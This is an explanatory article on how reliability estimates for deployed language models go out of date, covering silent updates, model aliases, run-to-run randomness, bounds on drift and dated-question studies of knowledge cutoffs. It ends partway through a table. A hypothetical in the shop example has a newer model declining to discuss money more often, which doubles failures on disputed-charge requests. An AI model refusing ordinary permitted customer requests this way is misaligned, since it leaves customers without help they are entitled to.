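# How Long Reliability Estimates for Deployed Language Models Stay Valid

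## What a reliability estimate covers and how it goes out of date

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of a word). Developers test their models before release, and companies that build products on them often run their own tests. These tests often produce a failure rate. For example, if an assistant answers 21 of 1,000 sample requests wrongly, its estimated failure rate is about 2.1%. People then rely on that figure for months or years.

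A *reliability estimate* is a failure rate of this kind, or an upper limit on one, measured for a particular system and mix of requests on a particular date. *Drift* is any later change in the system, the requests or the world that can make the estimate wrong. Two practical questions are how long an estimate keeps describing the product people use, and whether two common precautions can keep it current. In *version pinning*, the customer asks the provider for one named, unchanging version of the model. In *scheduled re-testing*, the customer repeats the test periodically.

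### The system that a user meets

Training produces a model's *weights*, a very large set of numbers that determine the probability of each possible next token. The two main stages are pre-training, in which the model learns from an enormous body of text, and fine-tuning, in which the developer adjusts it to chat, follow instructions and decline certain requests. According to the 2023 essay *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pre-training takes months for the largest models and is so expensive that developers never repeat it, but they fine-tune regularly.

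A language model's weights stay fixed once training ends, and conversations with users do not change them. Further training produces a different set of weights, which the developer can release under a new name or the existing one.

The weights are only one part of the system that users interact with. Suppose an online shop puts an assistant on its website. When a customer types a question, the shop's software puts a *system prompt* before it, which contains standing instructions about tone, refunds and what the assistant may promise. A retrieval component searches the shop's documents and attaches the passages that look relevant. All of this is sent to the model's provider, where a router picks the model or the group of machines that will handle it, and a safety classifier (usually a smaller model) checks for forbidden content. Serving software then runs the weights and picks the tokens one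 at a time. A change at any of these steps can change the answer.

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts changes to deployed language models into three layers. The model layer covers changes to the weights, including *quantization*, which stores them at lower numerical precision so that the model needs fewer computing resources to run. The system layer covers changes to system prompts, classifiers, retrieval, routing, tool access and the amount of computation allowed per answer. The surface layer covers differences between ways of accessing the model, such as a company's chatbot and its API (the interface through which other software sends requests).

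Abraham and Bucknall observe that governance rules mostly apply to the model layer, although many changes after release happen elsewhere. In *Model IDs and versioning*, part of its documentation for the Claude models, Anthropic promises fixed weights for each model ID but warns that the router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around them can change, which occasionally causes minor differences in what users see.

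A failure rate that a developer measures on the bare model, with a bare prompt, doesn't cover everything the shop's customers encounter, so the shop needs an estimate for the whole chain.

### How one estimate can fail in three ways

An overall failure rate is an average over kinds of request. If $q_i$ is the share of requests of kind $i$, and $f_i$ is the rate at which the system fails on that kind, then

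$$F = \sum_i q_i f_i .$$

The shares $q_i$ describe what people ask. The rates $f_i$ depend on both the system and the world, because facts about the world determine which answers are right.

In this example, which uses invented numbers, the shop's assistant was tested in January and is still in use in December. In January, 70% of customers ask where their order is, 20% ask about the rules for returns, and 10% dispute a charge. The assistant fails on 1%, 2% and 10% of these requests, respectively. Each of the last three columns below changes one thing and keeps the other two as they were in January.

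| Kind of request (share × failure rate) | January | December, requests change | December, world changes | December, system changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order tracking | 70% × 1% | 50% × 1% | 70% × 1% | 70% × 1% |
| Return rules | 20% × 2% | 20% × 2% | 20% × 51% | 20% × 2% |
| Disputed charges | 10% × 10% | 30% × 10% | 10% × 10% | 10% × 20% |
| Overall failure rate | 2.1% | 3.9% | 11.9% | 3.1% |

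In the requests column, holiday shopping brings more disputes over charges. The assistant is as good at each kind of request as it was in January, but its failure rate nearly doubles because customers ask more of the questions it handles badly. A difference like this between the mix of requests in the test and the mix in use is called a *distribution shift*.

For the world column, suppose the shop cuts its return period from 30 days to 14 over the summer and nobody edits the system prompt. Half of the questions about returns depend on the length of that period. The assistant still answers them as it did before, and all of those answers are now wrong.

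The system column shows a hypothetical case in which the provider switches the model name the shop uses to a newer model in October. The newer model declines to discuss money more often, so failures on disputed charges double.

If all three happen in the same year, the rate is 16.7%. Adding up the three separate increases would give 14.7%; the difference arises because disputes have become both more common and harder for the assistant. Someone who studies each source of drift alone will therefore tend to misjudge their combined effect. Correcting the shop's system prompt also changes the system, so the corrected assistant needs its own test.

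In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used a benchmark in which a model talks to simulated airline customers, looks up records and issues refunds. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common rule violation across all the models they examined. They had to leave out 24 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them, such as wrong answer keys. An estimate can therefore be wrong from the start, and re-running the same flawed test later would not reveal the error. Rabanser and colleagues recommend retesting deployed systems over time, since databases move, data formats change and real-world conditions diverge from those of the original test.

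A January reliability estimate can formally bound December's reliability, but only given some limit on how much the requests and the correct answers have changed.

A model's own knowledge also goes out of date. Developers publish a *stated cutoff*, the date at which the training data ends. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* model page gives 30 April 2026, so the weights contain no information from after that date, though a system that searches the web can fill some of the gap. A model may also know the last months before its cutoff poorly, so Anthropic's *Models overview* lists two dates for each model, the end of the training data and the date up to which knowledge is "most extensive and reliable". For one model, these are January 2026 and August 2025. A model's *effective cutoff* for a subject is the date up to which tests show that it knows that subject.

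### Snapshots, aliases, endpoints and silent updates

It is often hard to tell from the outside whether the system has changed, partly because of how providers name models. A *snapshot* is one fixed version of a model, and OpenAI tells customers that snapshots let them "lock in a specific version of the model". An *alias* is a name that the provider can point at a newer snapshot without changing the name. OpenAI's *Chat Latest* page describes the alias `chat-latest`, which points to whichever fast general-purpose model ChatGPT currently uses. OpenAI moved it again on 7 October 2026, according to its changelog. Google also offers "latest" names for its Gemini models and swaps the model behind them with each new release.

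You can't tell from the form of a model's name whether it is an alias or a fixed snapshot. Anthropic's `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that version, while `claude-sonnet-4-6`, which has the same form, is itself a snapshot. The model behind a name can also change while the name stays the same. Abraham and Bucknall traced the name `deepseek-chat`, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, through ten documented releases in nineteen months. A company that tested `deepseek-chat` at the start of that period and kept using that name would have been quoting a failure rate for a model it no longer used. Providers make different promises about their snapshots, and the rest of the system can change even when the model name is pinned.

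An *endpoint* is one model as served by one provider at one network address. (OpenAI's documentation instead uses the word for the various routes into its API.) When anyone can download a model's weights, several companies, called *inference hosts*, may serve the same model. For example, Together AI publishes the numerical precision at which it runs OpenAI's downloadable model gpt-oss-120b, while Groq serves the same model without disclosing its precision. These are separate endpoints, and a test of one is at best indirect evidence about the other.

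A *silent update* is a change that materially affects what users get and that the provider does not publicly disclose. An undisclosed change to a safety classifier or a routing rule counts even if the weights stay the same, but a new model released with public notes and a version number does not. Abraham and Bucknall use a stricter working definition for scoring providers, under which an update is silent unless the disclosure ties it to a named version and an effective date. An update announced in a changelog only as "improvements", with no version named, would still be silent.

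### Why one changed answer proves little

Suppose the shop's manager asks the assistant the same question in January and in December and gets a good answer, then a bad one. The cause might be drift, but it might also be chance, because a language model normally picks each token by a weighted random draw.

For every possible next token $i$ the model computes a score $y_i$, and the serving software turns the scores into probabilities:

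$$p_i = \frac{e^{y_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{y_j/T}} .$$

$T$ is the *temperature*, which controls how random the draw is. If two candidate tokens have scores of 2 and 1, the higher-scoring token is drawn about 73% of the time at $T=1$ and about 88% at $T=0.5$. As $T$ approaches zero, this share approaches 100%. At a temperature of zero, the same input should therefore "at least theoretically" lead to the same output every time (*The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, 2025).

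Language models often give different answers to the same question even when their settings are meant to prevent it. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) gave five models the same multiple-choice questions ten times, with the temperature at zero and every other setting held constant. On some tasks, accuracy differed by 5 to 15 percentage points between the best and worst runs. With five worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o answered 44 of 100 college mathematics questions correctly in all ten runs and another 44 correctly in only some of them. The likely cause is the serving software, which processes many users' requests together to save time. Atil and colleagues could only speculate about this for commercial services, but when they ran one small model on their own machines without such optimisations, its answers were identical every time.

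Those models date from 2023 and 2024. Newer ones have not cured the problem: Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times on 15 models with release dates up to mid-2026 and found that success on a given task still varied a good deal from run to run. Their measure of this is

$$C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} (2\hat p_t - 1)^2 ,$$

where $N$ is the number of tasks and $\hat p_t$ is the share of runs in which the model succeeds on task $t$. Imagine one assistant that always succeeds on eight tasks out of ten and always fails on the other two, and another that succeeds four times in five on every task. Both have an average success rate of 80%. The steady assistant scores $C=1$ and the erratic one 0.36. If the steady one fails in December on a task it passed in January, something has very probably changed. For the erratic one, a failure after an earlier success is what one expects a fifth of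 the time.

Results from whole tests also vary by chance. An assistant with a true failure rate of 2.1% will produce about 21 failures in 1,000 requests, give or take four or five, so a second test that finds 26 gives little reason to suspect drift.

Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, say a hosted model's answers may change because of new weights, a new safety policy, a change in the serving system, or ordinary randomness. These causes were hard to separate in their own small trial. A database function that Claude Sonnet 4 wrote passed all their tests one day, and the next day its code failed a test for safe encoding. They took this as a hint of an unannounced change to the infrastructure, but chance explains it about as well. They ran each prompt only three to five times, by hand through the web interface, and elsewhere in the trial identical prompts passed in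 one run and failed in another.

### Behaviour, capability and reliability

Even when a model's performance has clearly changed, it may not have lost any ability. A model's *capability* is what it can do given a suitable prompt, and its *behaviour* is what it does with the prompt it receives. Fine-tuning can change behaviour a lot while leaving capability largely unchanged.

A dispute from 2023 shows the difference between a change in behaviour and a change in capability. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 and reported large changes, some for the worse. One of their tests asked whether each of 500 numbers was prime, and all 500 were. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* describes a repeat of the test with 500 composite numbers. The March version of GPT-4 nearly always answered "prime" and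 the June version nearly always answered "composite", and in most cases neither had carried out the divisions. GPT-4's behaviour had changed, but its ability to identify primes had stayed close to nil. Its failure rate therefore depended on the questions. Between March and June it rose sharply on primes and fell sharply on composites, and it would have stayed near one half on an even mixture.

Reliability can also fall while capability holds steady. The June version of GPT-4 tended to add explanatory text around the code it wrote, and Chen, Zaharia and Zou counted such output as a failure because it would not run as it stood. They did not check whether the code was correct. The added text matters little to a programmer who reads the answer and copies out the code, but it breaks a product that feeds the output straight into another program, even though a different prompt would bring the old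 format back. In the shop's case, reliability fell because the return period changed, although the model's behaviour and capability stayed the same.

A more capable model is not necessarily more reliable. Rabanser and colleagues use "reliability" to mean more than a failure rate. They include consistency between runs, tolerance of rephrased requests and faulty tools, and whether a model's stated confidence matches its results. Over 24 months, models became much more accurate, but their combined reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on a second benchmark of general research and web-browsing tasks.

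A newer model may also do worse on particular tasks while its overall score rises, according to evidence cited by Chishti and colleagues. In their own trial of seven Claude models, results for database queries and login functions were stable across models, but results for strictly formatted data varied. If the shop switched to a stronger model, $f_i$ could fall for order tracking and rise for disputed charges. The January estimate would then be out of date even if the new assistant were better overall, and the shop could not tell from a published average score which customers now fared worse.

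## Theory: how far an old test result can be carried forward

The shop's January test is evidence about December only to the extent that December resembles January. Machine-learning researchers usually assume that resemblance. They measure a model's error on examples held back from training and expect the same error in use. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) explains that this works if the test examples and the later requests are independent draws from one distribution. Language models violate this condition because text keeps changing.

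Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, uses *temporal validity* for the period over which an audit result still correctly describes what a model name returns. Theory can show how much change a result can tolerate and still hold, but no formula gives the period in months. Part of the reasoning comes from work on ordinary software in the early 1990s.

### Reliability in a particular environment

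Programs do not wear out. Their faults are present from the first day, and on any given input a program is either right or wrong. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) attributed the randomness of failures to the unpredictable sequence of inputs a program receives from the outside world, some of which hit a fault. The failure rate therefore depends on both the program and its inputs. Their formulas assume a constant rate. They noted that if the rate varied, testers would need a separate estimate for every moment of interest.

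Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a product's reliability is really "the reliability of the product working in a particular environment". The same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. Test results predict reliability in use only if the test cases are statistically representative of that use. Engineers could not convert a result from one environment to another because they had no way to measure how demanding each environment was. A builder can gain a margin of safety by loading a beam beyond anything it will carry in service. Software testers can rarely do the same, because software failures come from specific, non-obvious combinations of events rather than from too much of some measurable stress.

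Even if nothing changes, a failure-free record is limited evidence of future reliability. Littlewood and Strigini show that, for an observer who starts with no opinion about the software, the chance of a further failure-free time $t$ after a failure-free time $t_0$ is $t_0/(t_0+t)$. If we count requests instead of time, an assistant that has handled 3,000 test requests without a failure has a 50% chance of handling the next 3,000 without one, and about a 9% chance of handling the next 30,000.

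Both 1993 papers dealt with systems such as flight controls, where the target might be one failure in a billion. Butler and Finelli calculated that testing a single copy to that standard, for a ten-hour mission, would take more than a million years. Testing for a failure rate of a few per cent doesn't take nearly as long, and Littlewood and Strigini accepted that existing methods could often establish modest reliability. For language models, then, their argument about testing time is easier to answer than their argument that reliability depends on the environment.

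### Deriving a limit on the change

Suppose that at date $t$ requests arrive according to a mix $Q_t$. For each request $x$, let $a_t(x)$ be the right answer at that date and $g_t(x)$ the outcome that the system produces. The failure rate is the probability that they differ:

$$F_t = \Pr_{x\sim Q_t}\left[g_t(x)\neq a_t(x)\right].$$

An "outcome" here is the substance of a reply, so two wordings of "you have 14 days" count as the same outcome. Date 0 is the date of the test.

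Take the requests first. Let $B_t$ be the set of all requests that today's system gets wrong by today's standards. The *total variation distance* between two mixes, written $d$, is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any one set of requests. Since $B_t$ is one such set, its share of today's mix can exceed its share of the old mix by at most $d$:

$$F_t = Q_t(B_t) \le Q_0(B_t) + d .$$

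The next step stays with the old mix and asks how a request can end up in $B_t$. If the old system answered it correctly, the right answer is still the same, and the new system gives the same outcome as the old one, then the new system must be correct too. So every request in $B_t$ breaks at least one of those conditions. The old system fails on a share $F_0$ of the old mix. Let $A$ be the share whose right answer has changed and $V$ the share on which the two versions give different outcomes. The chance that at least one condition breaks is no greater than the sum of the separate chances, which gives $Q_0(B_t) \le F_0 + A + V$. Putting the steps together,

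$$F_t \le F_0 + d + A + V .$$

Swapping the two dates in the argument gives the lower limit, so the failure rate can rise or fall by at most $d + A + V$.

The first two terms come from the study of *domain adaptation*, which asks when a classifier trained on one kind of data will work on another. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) uses the example of a spam filter trained on one group's email and then given to a new user. Its first theorem shows that the filter's error on the new email is at most the sum of its error on the old email, a distance between the two mixes of email, and the difference in what counts as spam. That distance is twice the total variation distance and is added in full, so the limit above is tighter in that term. The theorem has no term for versions because the classifier does not change between the two settings. That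 term comes from the triangle inequality, which the paper uses elsewhere. It guarantees that the rate at which two labellings disagree is at most the sum of the rates at which each disagrees with a third.

### Estimating the three terms

The shop can estimate $d$ from its logs alone, without grading any answers. If it sorts requests into kinds with shares $q_i$ in January and $q_i'$ in December, then $d = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |q_i' - q_i|$. Here, a fifth of all requests moved from order tracking to disputed charges, so $d$ is 20%.

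The measured distance depends on how requests are sorted into kinds. Three broad kinds hide any change within a kind, such as a new sort of dispute. Very narrow kinds make chance differences look like change. If a mix consists of 1,000 equally common kinds and never changes, two samples of 1,000 requests from it will still show an apparent distance of about 52%. Ben-David and colleagues state more generally that no one can accurately estimate this distance from finite samples of arbitrary distributions. They also consider the distance too strict a measure, because it covers every conceivable set of requests, including many that no classifier of the type under study would get wrong.

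Ben-David and colleagues replace $d$ with a distance that a classifier can measure. The classifier is trained to tell old requests, labeled 0, from new ones, labeled 1. If it does no better than guessing, the two sets look alike. If the best available classifier mistakes 45% of January's requests for December's and 45% of December's for January's, the figure used in place of $d$ is one minus the sum of those error rates, or 0.10. *Empirically Estimable Classification Bounds Based on a New Divergence Measure* (2014) proposes another distance designed to be estimated from data and uses it in a limit with the same three parts (old error, changed labels, distance between inputs). Such figures are useful for tracking, but the classifier's figure is a floor on $d$, because a better classifier might find more difference. Ben-David and colleagues can use theirs in a guarantee because they restrict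 the kinds of mistake the spam filter can make. Nobody has a comparably simple description of the requests on which a large language model fails.

*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) points out that writing down a probability distribution over all possible inputs to an open-ended product does not show that future conversations will follow it. What people type depends on the interface, their own choices and the model's earlier replies. Assuming a distribution may be justified for a narrow workflow, such as questions about returns, but not for a general chatbot.

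To estimate the answer term, $A$, staff who know the facts draw a random sample of the January test requests and check whether each entry in the answer key still holds, without running the model. Ben-David and colleagues expected this term to be small in practice, which is reasonable for their examples, since whether a word is a noun does not depend much on where the text comes from. Prices, laws and return periods are less stable. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) warns that even a distance of zero between the two sets of inputs may not be enough. The shop's return period is an example, because customers asked the same questions in both months but the right answer changed for 10% of all requests.

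For $V$, Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, define a suitable statistic, the probability that two consecutive versions of a system produce different outcomes on the same request. They estimate it on a *regression set*, a fixed collection of requests that testers rerun after every update, and recommend also using a fresh set of shifted requests. Their outcomes are broad types, such as answering, declining, passing the case to a person or authorising an action. They warn that the statistic misses a change in an answer's content if the type stays the same. An assistant that switched from right answers to wrong ones on every request would show no disagreement in these types, so for the limit above, the comparison has to be fine enough to register a change in correctness.

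Ordinary randomness, by contrast, raises $V$. The erratic assistant, which succeeds four times in five, will get a different outcome on 32% of repeated requests, so testers who compare single runs would get a $V$ of 32 points even if the assistant had not changed. Running each request several times and comparing success rates reduces this error. Small updates also add up. If each of ten updates changes 1% of outcomes, the last version may differ from the tested one on as many as 10% of requests, so the useful comparison is with the version that testers measured, or with its saved answers if the provider has withdrawn it.

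$V$ can be above zero even when the weights do not change. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) examines a method that uses thresholds set on past examples to produce a set of candidate answers that should contain the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. The paper keeps the tasks and right answers fixed and changes only the configuration in which the model runs. The scores can then follow a different distribution from the one used to set the thresholds, so the set may no longer contain the right answer at the chosen rate. Facchini calls such changes in delivery *version drift* and distinguishes them from *product drift*, in which a provider replaces or removes the model behind a name.

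Both kinds raise $V$, and Facchini argues that a customer cannot detect either one from the old audit result or the model's replies. Someone has to send the old requests again and compare the new replies with the old ones.

A provider's record of harmless updates gives a customer only limited grounds for skipping the comparison. Littlewood and Strigini considered a similar argument about development methods with a good record. Starting from ignorance, the expected chance of another success after $n$ successes in $n$ trials is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. Ten harmless updates would give 11/12, or about 92%, and even this assumes that the next update is the same sort of event as the previous ten. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are. They also noted that the harm a bad fix can do has no upper limit.

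### Why the strictest claims expire first

Suppose an assistant passes 3,000 test requests without a failure. If its true failure rate were $p$, the chance of such a result would be $(1-p)^{3000}$. That chance falls to 5% when $p$ is about 0.1%, so 0.1% is the 95% upper limit on the failure rate. Now let 2% of the request mix shift, let 0.5% of the tested requests acquire a new right answer, and let the new version disagree with the old one on 1% of them. The worst case is

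$$0.1\% + 2\% + 0.5\% + 1\% = 3.6\% .$$

The limit is now 36 times as high. If the same changes affect an assistant with a measured failure rate of 10%, its worst case is 13.5%, about a third higher. The drift is 3.5 points in both cases, but it matters far more when the measured failure rate is very low.

Tolerances lead to the same conclusion. Suppose the first assistant's owner can accept 0.2% and the second's can accept 15%. The first claim can drift by 0.1 percentage points before it exceeds its tolerance and the second by 5, so at the same pace of change the first expires in one-fiftieth of the time. It is also harder to check that the first has stayed within its limit. To show with 95% confidence that two versions disagree on no more than 0.1% of requests, a tester needs about 3,000 comparisons with no disagreements, as many requests as in the original test. The comparisons take less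 work, though, because a person only needs to judge the disagreements.

### Worst case and likely case

The limit is a worst case, not a forecast. It assumes that the system fails on every request entering the mix, that it gives a wrong answer wherever the correct answer has changed, and that every disagreement between versions is a new mistake. Abbas and colleagues note that an update may also change outcomes for the better. The shop's invented figures show how much the gap between the limit and the actual result varies, assuming that the newer model's only change was extra refusals on disputed charges.

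| Change since January | $d$ | $A$ | $V$ | Worst case | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 20% | 0 | 0 | 22.1% | 3.9% |
| World | 0 | 10% | 0 | 12.1% | 11.9% |
| System | 0 | 0 | 1% | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| All of these | 20% | 10% | 1% | 33.1% | 16.7% |

The worst case is far too pessimistic for the change in requests. Customers moved from a kind of request with a 1% failure rate to one with a 10% rate, whereas the limit allows for a move from 0% to 100%. The other two changes come very close to their limits, because an assistant that keeps repeating an outdated rule fails on every request that the new rule affects.

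The limit is loosest when someone correctly updates the system to match a change in the right answers. If the shop cuts its return period and corrects the system prompt on the same day, 10% of right answers change and 10% of outcomes change with them. The failure rate stays at 2.1%, but the limit rises to 22.1%. Running January's requests through today's system and grading the replies against today's answer key avoids this problem, because it measures the combined effect of the answer and version terms directly. Only $d$ is then left to account for. Grading against January's key would mark the assistant that still promises 30 days as correct.

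How safely one can assume that drift is benign depends on what the estimate is used for. A manager choosing between two models needs a good guess about the coming months, and *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* reports that evaluations which take time into account more often pick the model that later performs best. A statement such as "this assistant fails on no more than one request in a thousand" is a claim about the worst case, so it can't rest on that assumption. For example, customers who discover that a certain story gets them an undeserved refund will tell it more often, which raises the share of requests on which the assistant fails.

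### Reweighting the old results

When only the mix of requests has changed, the shop can often do much better than the worst case. It keeps January's failure rate for each kind of request and applies December's shares. The 1,000 January tests contained 700 requests about orders, 200 about returns and 100 about disputes, with 7, 4 and 10 failures. Each old result gets a weight equal to its kind's new share divided by its old share, which is about 0.71 for orders, 1 for returns and 3 for disputes:

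$$0.71\times 7 + 1\times 4 + 3\times 10 \approx 39 \text{ failures per } 1{,}000 .$$

That is the correct 3.9%, and the shop obtains it without testing anything again.

The method works only if the right answers and the system have both stayed the same. Mohri's lecture slides, *Advanced Machine Learning*, include the first condition in the definition of the problem, which he calls sample bias correction. The method also makes the estimate less precise. Only 100 January tests concerned disputes, and each now counts three times, so the standard error of the overall estimate roughly doubles, from under half a percentage point to nearly one. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) describes guarantees for weighted learning that depend on the size of the old sample and on the Rényi divergence, a measure that grows as the weights become more unequal.

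A change in the mix of requests weakens strict claims too. Suppose 90 of the 3,000 clean tests concerned disputes. Zero failures in 90 tests is compatible with a failure rate on disputes of up to about 3.3%. If disputes grow from 3% to 30% of requests, the upper limit on the overall failure rate rises from 0.1% to about 1%, even though no test has failed and only the mix has changed.

Reweighting fails for kinds of request that the old test didn't include, because there are no results to reweight. If the shop starts selling gift cards in the autumn and 5% of December's customers ask about them, the January test can't rule out any failure rate on those questions, from 0% to 100%. The review mentions a guarantee that covers such requests, but it assumes that the error on them is small, which is what the shop wants to find out.

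A mixed calculation uses the old results where they apply. Let $u$ be the share of new requests that belong to untested kinds, and let a superscript $w$ mark a figure reweighted to the tested part of the new mix. Then

$$F_t \le (1-u)\,(F_0^w + A^w + V^w) + u .$$

In the worked example, the limit stays at about 3.6% if the 2% shift consists entirely of untested kinds of request. If the shift only changes the mix of kinds that the test covered well, the limit falls to about 1.6%, provided that the weights barely alter the other figures. Either way, the shop needs to know which requests are new, and broad labels can hide that. For example, filing a gift-card complaint under "disputed charges" would assign it January's 10% failure rate without evidence that the rate applies.

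Medical safety tests can leave out an entire language. *Safety That Does Not Transfer* (2026) describes a test in Hausa, a West African language, in which a frontier model followed clinical guidelines on every form of question, but the smaller models that low-resource settings can run did not. The study covers only 128 responses on three medical conditions, so its failure rates mean little outside it. Its more useful point is that a safety claim is "not false so much as inapplicable" when the tests never included the language of use, and that the original evaluation contains no sign of this.

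*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* recommends that regulators require explicit limits on the tasks, populations, languages, interfaces, tools and model versions that a performance claim covers, with evidence connecting the tests to those limits. The shop's January figure would then come with a list of the kinds of question it covers and the model version tested, and questions about gift cards would be outside that list from the day the cards went on sale.

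## Experiments with dated questions: how model knowledge goes stale

The return period in the shop example is a private rule that no model could have learned in training, so the shop has to supply it. An assistant without a search tool relies on its weights for public facts, such as who governs a country or which drug doctors recommend, and each change in those facts adds to $A$, the share of right answers that have changed.

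*Mind the Gap* (Lazaridou et al., 2021) assessed how well language models generalise over time. Many later studies use dated questions. Researchers collect facts and the date each became true, write a question about each fact, and ask a model that cannot search the web. They then grade the answers, sort them by date and look for the point where the grades drop.

### Where a model's accuracy falls

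*LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) started from about 80,000 news items published between 2021 and 2025. A language model drafted about 8,400 candidate questions, and the researchers checked them by hand and kept 1,713, roughly seven per week. The answers had to be impossible to know before the news broke. That condition allows a question about when Disney announced Bob Iger's return as chief executive but rules out one about the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021.

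The researchers told each model to answer briefly and to write "I don't know" if it did not know the answer. A grading model then gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points after comparing it with the reference. On a sample of 500 questions, its grades agreed well with those of two human annotators.

An algorithm called PELT finds the drops. It cuts the dated sequence of grades into segments, choosing the cuts that minimise a cost. For shifts in an average, a common form of the cost is

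$$\sum_{k}\sum_{i\in k}(s_i-\bar s_k)^2+\beta m ,$$

where $s_i$ is the grade on question $i$, $\bar s_k$ is the average grade in segment $k$, $m$ is the number of cuts and $\beta$ is a penalty for each one. Extra cuts always fit the grades more closely, so without the penalty the algorithm would cut at every wobble. It needs no advance guess about how many breaks there are, so it can find several in one model.

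| Model | Stated cutoff | Breaks found | Refusals after the last break |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024 snapshot) | October 2023 | October 2023 | 99% |
| Grok 4 | November 2024 | November 2024, January 2025 | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | February 2023, December 2024 | 95% |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | February 2023, May 2024 | 46% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | February 2023, September 2023 | 96% |
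| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2023 | 32% |

For GPT-4o and Grok 4, the breaks fall close to the stated cutoff. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 points on events up to February 2023, 0.93 on events from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that its developer first trained it on data up to early 2023 and later added a more limited selection of newer material. In that case, anyone relying on the stated cutoff would miss a loss of knowledge that began almost two years before it.

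That explanation may be wrong. Eleven of the models, from nine developers, have their first break on either 19 or 26 February 2023, and nine companies are unlikely to have ended a phase of training within a week of each other. The questions may instead become harder around that date, or the companies may rely on a common source of web text that has less material from then on. The later breaks vary much more from model to model, so they are better evidence about individual models.

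Refusals also make the results harder to interpret. Developers often train models to decline questions about events after a declared date, so a model may appear not to know an answer that its weights contain. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 47% of questions in its middle period, up from 29% before. The test cannot show how much of that rise comes from missing knowledge and how much from caution.

Models that rarely refuse go on answering after their knowledge runs out. gpt-oss-120b declined only 32% of questions about events after its break, and the smallest Gemma 3 model declined 13%. Asking a model for its cutoff doesn't help much. For example, gpt-oss-120b gave September 2021, two years before its measured break.

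A few answers after a break still earn full marks. One model earned them on 20 of the 252 questions beyond its cutoff, through lucky guesses or grading errors. For example, when a question asks for the date of the boxer George Foreman's death in March 2025, the grader may give a high mark to an answer that he is still alive, because it sounds reasonable. This noise is too small to hide a large drop, but it is a reason to treat the break dates as approximate. All the models date from August 2025 or earlier, so their break dates are of little use for judging the systems of late 2026.

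### Why knowledge can end before the stated cutoff

Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, introduced the term "effective cutoff" and measured it without asking any questions. They took the 5,000 most edited Wikipedia pages and collected a version of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023. They then measured how well each model predicted each version, using *perplexity*:

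$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i\right),$$

where $p_i$ is the probability the model gives to the $i$-th token of the text. Low perplexity means that the text is unsurprising to the model. The month whose versions have the lowest perplexity is the effective cutoff for Wikipedia. It marks the version of the pages that the model matches best, which is a narrower idea than the last date on which it knows anything about them.

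For three model families trained on a dataset called the Pile, perplexity dipped sharply on Wikipedia versions from March 2020, almost exactly matching their stated date. The match failed for RedPajama, an open copy of the recipe for Meta's LLaMA model. Its training data included a complete copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but its perplexity was lowest on versions from mid-2019.

Cheng and colleagues could search the training data of these open models and found two causes. New web crawls contain many old pages, including out-of-date copies of Wikipedia articles on other sites. The filters developers use to remove duplicates also miss many copies that differ only slightly, such as in spacing or citation numbers. In RedPajama, more than 80% of the Wikipedia documents were older than 2023, so the training data repeated the old versions many times and usually contained the newest one once.

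The Pile avoided this because its makers deliberately included their copy of Wikipedia three times. When Cheng and colleagues tested a version of one model trained without the repeats, the sharp dip disappeared and the effective cutoff moved earlier.

The gap between a model's stated and effective cutoffs affects subjects whose pages people keep rewriting, such as tax rules, more than subjects that grow by adding new documents. For *New York Times* articles, which don't change after publication, the effective cutoffs matched the end of the training data. A stated cutoff of 2023 could be accurate for news and years too late for tax advice. The method for estimating effective cutoffs needs the model's token probabilities, so an outsider can't apply it to every commercial model. There is no public information on whether today's developers still have the same problem.

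Old text in the training data can also keep a model from using newer knowledge it has. Govindan, Pagnucco and Song (2025), in *Temporal Alignment of Time Sensitive Facts with Activation Engineering*, asked Llama 2, whose cutoff is September 2022, for the current prime minister of Japan. The smallest version named Yoshihide Suga, who left office in 2021. When they added a signal representing the year 2022 to the model's internal state, it named his successor, Fumio Kishida, who was in office that year. A new prompt or a small adjustment can sometimes fix an error like this because the model already has the newer fact.

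### Stale recall and confabulation

An assistant that names the wrong prime minister may be naming a former one or someone who never held the office. In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) built a dataset of 3,511 questions to distinguish these errors. The questions cover 1,342 facts about heads of government, sports coaches, chairs of organisations and owners of companies. For each fact, the researchers took the full list of holders and dates from Wikidata, a public database, as it stood on 27 April 2026. They put the questions to six small open models with cutoffs between September 2022 and June 2024, and sorted the answers into five states.

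| State | Has the fact changed since the model's cutoff? | Answer | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable-correct | No | Right | Chair of the Bank of England in 2014: Carney |
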